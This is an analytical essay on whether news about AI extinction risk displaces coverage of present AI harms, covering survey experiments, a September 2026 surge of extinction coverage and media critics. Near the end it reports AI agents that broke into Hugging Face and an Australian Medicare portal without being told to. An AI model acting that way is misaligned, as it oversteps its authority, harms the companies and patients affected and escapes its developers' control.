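Hoes and Gilardi collected some data that could help answer this question. In Study 1, participants ranked outcomes by impact and could sign a petition for responsible AI development. In Study 2, participants also ranked outcomes by likelihood and gave their views on AI policy. The article's main results cover only the capability, likelihood and impact ratings. The data are public, so other researchers could check whether extinction headlines moved present harms down the rankings.

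*From Catastrophic to Concrete* describes an October 2025 test in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. For each question, they picked the message most likely to make them act, for example by contacting a representative, and the one least likely to. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

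Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. Those about inequality and mental health did worse, although a single unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for mental health. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

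When these messages competed directly, warnings about extinction did no better than warnings about jobs. This result rests on only three messages about extinction, a small sample of what anyone could write. The paper's authors also work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, but they want more public pressure to reduce AI risks, including catastrophic ones, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about extinction look unpopular.

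The test does not show whether hearing about extinction changes what people choose. To find out, researchers would have to give half the participants extinction news to read first, then compare how often each half picked jobs or inequality. A low score for extinction doesn't rule out an effect, since people can find a message unpersuasive and still care less about the next one.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* reports studies in the United States and China in which most participants considered preventing extinction from any cause one of several important priorities, alongside healthcare, poverty and education. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5 percent among American participants and 15 percent among Chinese participants. The median probability at which participants would make preventing extinction the very highest priority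 was around 30 percent, ranging from 20 to 40 percent across the studies. News coverage would have to raise the typical American's estimate about sixfold to reach that level.

That threshold is for first place, but a cause can lose support without another taking first place. Donors who give a little more to prevent extinction may take the money from a group that investigates biased software, or from their restaurant budget. An experiment could distinguish these two cases by giving participants $10 to divide between several AI causes, an unrelated charity and themselves. If the only options were AI causes, more money for preventing extinction would have to mean less for present harms, whatever people's priorities were.

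Changes in belief don't always lead to changes in behaviour either. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment in which 482 parents were told that AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills, and 511 were not. The information changed beliefs considerably, by 0.43 standard deviations, and moved the average expectation from benefit to harm. Demand for the tools hardly changed, but support for collective restrictions rose. The experiment wasn't about extinction, but its result is a reason not to use Hoes and Gilardi's ratings to predict what people will buy, read or support.

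### Readers, campaigners and lawmakers

Hoes and Gilardi's results changed the argument among critics less than they might have, because at least one prominent critic had already given up the claim that extinction headlines distract from present harms. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, called the results a good opportunity to admit having been "wrong about the distraction argument", but he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

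Narayanan thinks that talk of extinction has distracted neither individuals nor the coalitions that lobby for laws from present harms. As evidence about the coalitions, Narayanan says that campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work since President Biden's 2023 executive order, even though they are generally unwilling to work together. Mowshowitz suspects that, if anything, AI ethics has harmed work on extinction risk. In Mowshowitz's account, the association with AI ethics made "safety" a toxic word in the Trump administration, so officials who might have listened to arguments about extinction stopped listening. Both views are informed impressions of Washington, and the experiments can't show which is right.

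*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but does not show what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review contrasts the finding with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Both could be right, since a ministry can drop a subject that the public still cares about.

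The two researchers were also more cautious in public comments than in their paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems, which leaves open the possibility that it sometimes is.

Two readers of Mowshowitz's post raised further doubts. One asked whether news about present harms might reduce concern about extinction, since a result in one direction needn't hold in the other. The experiments can address this, because the group that read about immediate risks also rated existential ones, but in their text Hoes and Gilardi discuss only the effects of the existential-risk headlines.

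The other suggested that the finding may apply only to people with a superficial interest in AI, since committed members of each camp often dismiss the other camp's concerns. No experiment described here tested editors, campaigners or legislative staff, who are more likely than Prolific participants to have firm views about AI and who also have to divide fixed budgets and working hours.

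## The surge of extinction coverage in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In a post on X, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. The post had more than 100 million views within days. By the following week American evening newscasts were leading with the danger of extinction, and critics were again complaining that the topic distracted people from the harms AI was already causing.

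### From a post to the evening news

Other researchers had resigned over safety before, but this time a senior colleague publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Stanciuc (2026) reported the reply the next day in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger also put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

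Two more Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account, and Benton called it "broadly accurate". The Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the political response as faster and more bipartisan than the response to any earlier warning. Within about 48 hours Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders, who sits with the Democrats, was working on a bill to pause AI development and arranging a briefing for other senators. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

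Television gave the story its greatest prominence after Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for AI development to slow down. On 14 September the NBC host Savannah Guthrie opened *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!" and news of the executives' call. That evening ABC and NBC both led their newscasts with the danger, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026). ABC led with it again the next night, when President Trump called the warnings a "hoax". The quotations from NBC and from ABC's second broadcast come from *BROADCAST BIAS* (Graham, 2026), a hostile Fox News column republished by the radio station WFMD.

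### What the view counts measure

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with those of two researchers who had resigned earlier.

| Who resigned | From | When | Views of the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

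Coxon's post had at least 16 times as many views as Leike's, although Lichtenberg considers the two messages nearly identical. The gap with Sharma's post is even larger, but the view counts cover different lengths of time.

These numbers count views on X, so they don't measure a share of the news. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so one person can add several views, and someone who scrolls past counts as much as someone who reads every word. Lichtenberg confuses views with accounts when writing of "over 100 million accounts". Calculating a share would also require a matching figure for all posts about AI that week, and there is none. Nor is there one for posts about lost jobs and biased software.

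View counts can also miss a major news story. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he gave his warning in an interview with the New York Times. Lichtenberg gives no view count for it but lists it among the events that people kept referring to for years.

A post that spreads this far becomes news itself, so the views may have caused some of the coverage. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the spread, which could both be true. One is that Americans were already angry about the data centres that AI companies need. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64 percent had said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity prices. If this explanation is right, concern about a present harm helped a warning about catastrophe spread, which is almost the reverse of crowding out.

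The only evidence that the backlash against data centres helped Coxon's post spread is that the backlash came first. Sharma's resignation weakens the theory, because it came in February 2026, just as pollsters saw opinion on data centres turning, yet it reached a tiny fraction of Coxon's audience. Opposition was stronger by September, but the increase would have to explain a very large difference in audience.

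The other explanation is an availability cascade, a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People repeat a claim, and others find it more plausible because they keep hearing it, then repeat it themselves. The process can start by accident, for example when a few popular accounts share a post early. It works equally well for true and false claims. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence that Coxon was right, or that everyone who shared the post agreed with it.

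### The crowding-out claim returns

On 14 September the Intercept published a column by Lennard (2026), *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard's examples of subjects that people would neglect include data centres and the use of AI in war.

Lennard's main reason is that executives issued their warnings just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and supporting bans on AI in classrooms. Lennard also argues that the people who profit from the AI boom are likely to profit from investment in AI safety too. Lennard leaves open whether the executives believe what they say, and acknowledges that AI stocks had fallen during the latest warnings, which a company hoping to attract investors would not want.

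The timing gives executives a motive to change the subject, but it doesn't show that they succeeded. The column has no figures for coverage, and it links to recent reporting on the neglected subjects, including a Guardian article about pollution from data centres dated 8 September, the day Coxon resigned. Opposition to data centres had become a national issue despite three years of warnings about extinction. Lennard's argument applies better to what happened after the executives spoke, which Lennard could not yet judge in a column published the same week.

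Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made a milder version of the claim seven weeks later. In an interview published by Axios on 2 November, he said that people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but that nobody would be able to discuss anything else if the panic centred on extinction (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

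Mollick's main example was work. Mollick argued that AI will affect jobs whatever happens later, so governments should already be looking for ways to encourage companies to use it to help employees rather than replace them. Mollick also thought the debate neglected choices about health care and about schools, where AI does damage but could become a tutor for everyone. Some of these are missed benefits, so even a full count of present harms would leave out part of what Mollick thinks is missing.

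Mollick also said in the interview that he wanted journalists to report in detail on what happens inside companies that use AI. He was shocked by how rarely workers and managers appear in the coverage, adding, "It's all tech people talk." His complaint is consistent with a study of newspapers from 2021–22 by Vicsek and colleagues, in which about three-quarters of the articles quoted someone from a company, but he was giving his impression of coverage in 2026.

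"All the attention" is an exaggeration, since Axios gave Mollick space to talk about jobs. Mollick was promoting a book about living with AI, and the extinction debate gave the interviewer a reason to ask about it. An article like this counts as coverage of both kinds of risk, and it might not have existed without the warnings.

### Whether the warnings were news in their own right

Despite these criticisms, editors would have found it hard to justify ignoring the story, whatever they thought of the odds of extinction. The head of alignment science at a leading AI company had said that its future products might kill everyone and that it had no plan to prevent this. Three executives at rival companies then asked for a slowdown, senators responded, and the president contradicted them all.

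Axios comes close to making this argument, though it doesn't address the charge of distraction. It compares Hubinger's statement to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. It reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly heard a safety alarm when researchers meant a rough expression of uncertainty.

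Prominent people in AI had given similar odds before. Axios points out that Hinton had estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance of extinction, that Musk had gone as high as 20 percent, and that Amodei had spoken the year before of a 25 percent chance of things going very badly. This time the reaction was different and, according to Axios, so was the technology, since AI systems had become much better at hacking and at working without supervision. Many people also suspected marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion.

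Even if the warnings deserved the coverage, they could have displaced other stories. In Eisensee and Strömberg's example, a school shooting that was certainly news kept an Indian storm off American television. If the warnings were newsworthy, that helps rebut the charge that editors exaggerated, but whether the coverage crowded out other stories depends on what editors would have published instead.

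### How media critics judged the coverage

Karl Bode, who writes about technology and the press, had the harshest complaints. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) called the press's interest in doomsday a misdirection from a deadlier problem, the collapse of American regulators. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (Bode, 2026), he accused outlets including the New York Times of treating Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, as a brave whistleblower without asking for evidence. The harms he says are neglected include pollution, the treatment of workers and artists, and software that makes it harder for people to get health care.

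Bode is reasonable to ask reporters for evidence, but he misdescribes what they were reporting. Both essays present the warning as a claim that software had become conscious or soon would. In the statements Axios quotes, Hubinger is talking about whether people can control a system more capable than they are, and that could be a problem even if the system isn't conscious.

In the September essays, Bode accepts that criminals or hostile governments could use AI to make biological weapons or shut down an energy grid, and that fears about automated hacking are sincere. Bode objects to stories about machines acting on their own, so a count that put weapons and loss of control in one category could not test this objection. In the first essay, Bode also complains that the words "fascism", "corruption" and "deregulation" were conspicuously absent from the coverage, which anyone with an archive of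 the articles could easily check by searching for them.

Conservative critics disliked the same broadcasts. Bonilla, writing for NewsBusters, accused the media of echoing hysterical fears to help AI companies get regulation that would protect them from competitors, but praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. Bode, from the left, also expected the panic to produce laws that protect the big companies. Graham complained that the networks were offering forecasts instead of facts, and compared the coverage to earlier alarm about global warming.

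Some hosts on Fox News played the danger down. In *Fox News*, the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026) describes Greg Gutfeld comparing AI to a kitchen blender and Jesse Watters suggesting that AI companies were siding with the Democrats. Watters also joked that if the optimists were wrong, nobody would be left to know. The newsletter's author watched 20 hours of the channel in the week ending 20 September, but is openly hostile to it and chose the quotations, so they are better evidence that these views aired than of how much airtime they received.

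In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in the Irish Times, Linehan (2026) found that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". The public radio programme On the Media had already devoted an episode to the subject, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*. Reporters were now reporting on the coverage itself, and a count of items that mention extinction would include Lennard's column, Bode's essays and Watters's jokes along with the warnings these writers attacked.

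### No count for the autumn of 2026

News searches turned up no count of articles or airtime by type of risk for September to December 2026, though they could have missed an academic study. Piper and Pearman's comparison of four regions, published in October, did not sort articles by type of risk. We therefore can't yet reliably say whether catastrophic risk made up a tenth of AI news in that period or half of it.

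The missing figure can't be worked out from the lead stories on ABC and NBC. Suppose a newscast with 22 minutes of news opens with four minutes on extinction (an invented number) and has no other item on AI. Extinction then takes up 18 percent of the news time and 100 percent of the AI coverage. Because the programme's length is fixed, those four minutes displaced something else, but perhaps a story about a hurricane or a trial rather than a report on biased software.

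It would also be hard to test for crowding out in September 2026, because researchers would struggle to estimate how much coverage present harms would have received without the warnings. Bode traces Coxon's resignation to a recent series of hacks by AI agents. Those hacks did real damage, so the surge was not independent of news about present harms. The executives' call, the president's reply and Anthropic's coming share sale also followed within days of one another, while campaigning for the November midterm elections was making data centres a bigger story.

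Daily counts from August to October could still be a start, but many articles would fall under both kinds of risk. Lichtenberg's article about Coxon spends several paragraphs on data centres, and the Axios article on extinction ends by saying that Americans had soured on AI long before, over jobs, power bills and data centres.

### Data centres, jobs and lawsuits

Reporting on data centres continued. Two days after Coxon's resignation, the British journalist O'Malley (2026), in *The Guardian’s data centre reporting is needlessly hysterical*, complained of a "constant slew" of articles and comments against proposed data centres, most of them published in the Guardian. But O'Malley was describing a Facebook feed, which can make a few articles seem like many, and blamed the site's software for picking whatever kept people clicking.

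The subject was still in the news at the end of the month. On 29 September Salon published *Fox News tries to cool conservative anger over AI* (Tesfaye, 2026), about four Fox News hosts who were pushing back against that anger as data centres became an issue in the midterms. Environmental harm had appeared in under 2 percent of the articles about AI harms in the 27-country study, which ended in October 2024. That share had almost certainly grown since, but it is unknown how much of the growth lasted through the surge of extinction stories.

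There is less evidence about coverage of jobs. Axios mentioned them in its article on extinction, and Mollick discussed them at length in November. Neither article was original reporting on people who had lost work, so they don't show whether such reporting continued at its earlier rate.

New events also gave journalists reasons to write about present harms. On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Tech Policy Press covered the case in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints concern delusions, dangerous medical advice and suicide, which are all harms from a product already on sale.

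These examples show that newspapers still covered AI topics other than extinction. They can't rule out a partial drop in that coverage, since several such articles would be easy to find even if newspapers had cut their reporting on data centres by a third.

### When an AI agent breaks into a real system

Several of the 2026 stories are hard to classify as either catastrophic risk or present harm because they concern AI agents that broke into other people's computers. In July, AI agents from OpenAI carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without anyone telling them to. On the Today programme, Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic cited the attack as a reason to be "extremely worried", and Guthrie then raised "apocalyptic outcomes". Bode considers such hacks a real security problem with no bearing on the risk of extinction.

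The attack fits both definitions used here. AI that already existed harmed a real company. It was also a loss of human control, since the agents did something their developer had not asked for. The loss was limited, and humanity remained in charge, but warnings about losing control of more powerful systems concern the same kind of failure on a larger scale.

The studies would classify a news report about the attack in very different ways. The table gives the most likely result under each study's published categories. Most of the studies ended before anything like the attack had happened, so their coders never had to classify such a report.

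| Study | Likely category | Which kind of risk the figure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | Cyber-war and cybercrime, if the report has a word such as "cyber-attack" | Present harm |
| Vicsek and colleagues | Unforeseen risks and runaway AI | Closer to catastrophic risk |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Crime and cheating, or specific reported cases | Present harm |
| Sanguinetti and Palomo | Negative topic | Either, since the index combines them |
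| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | System and operational risks, existential risk, or both | Depends on the wording |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Either, since the domain combines them |
| Shen | Malicious use, and privacy and security | Present harm |
| Piper and Pearman | A cautionary moral | Either |
| OECD monitor | Incident | Present harm |

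In the 27-country study, a single sentence can change how an article is categorized. From a short report on the attack, GPT-4o might write only one summary, that an AI agent broke into a company's systems, which would probably go under system and operational risks. A longer report might also quote a scientist who fears that more capable agents could escape control for good. GPT-4o would then write a second summary, probably under existential risk, and the article would count in both categories. Two newspapers could therefore cover the same attack, and only one would add to the total for existential risk.

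The victim of an incident also affects which risks a story covers. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The failure of control was much like the one at Hugging Face, but a reporter writing about a health portal is more likely to discuss patients' privacy. On the MIT list, the privacy coverage would go under privacy and security, and the agent's behaviour under AI system safety. The three-month delay before the government learned of the breach could add a third label, because the socioeconomic domain includes weak regulation.

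Such stories could affect whether a count for September shows crowding out. In this invented example, newspapers publish more about both extinction and breaches by AI agents in September than in August.

| Articles | August | September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40 | 200 | +160 |
| Breaches by AI agents | 20 | 120 | +100 |
| All other present harms | 400 | 380 | −20 |
| Present harms if breaches count | 420 | 500 | +80 |

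Coverage of present harms grew by 80 articles during the surge if the breaches count as present harms, but fell by 20 if they count as catastrophic risk. The table lists the breaches on a separate line, which lets readers see both results. It also helps distinguish a newspaper that replaced its reporting on workers and pollution with stories about hacking from one that added the hacking stories to its other coverage, a distinction that critics such as Bode and Lennard would want to make.
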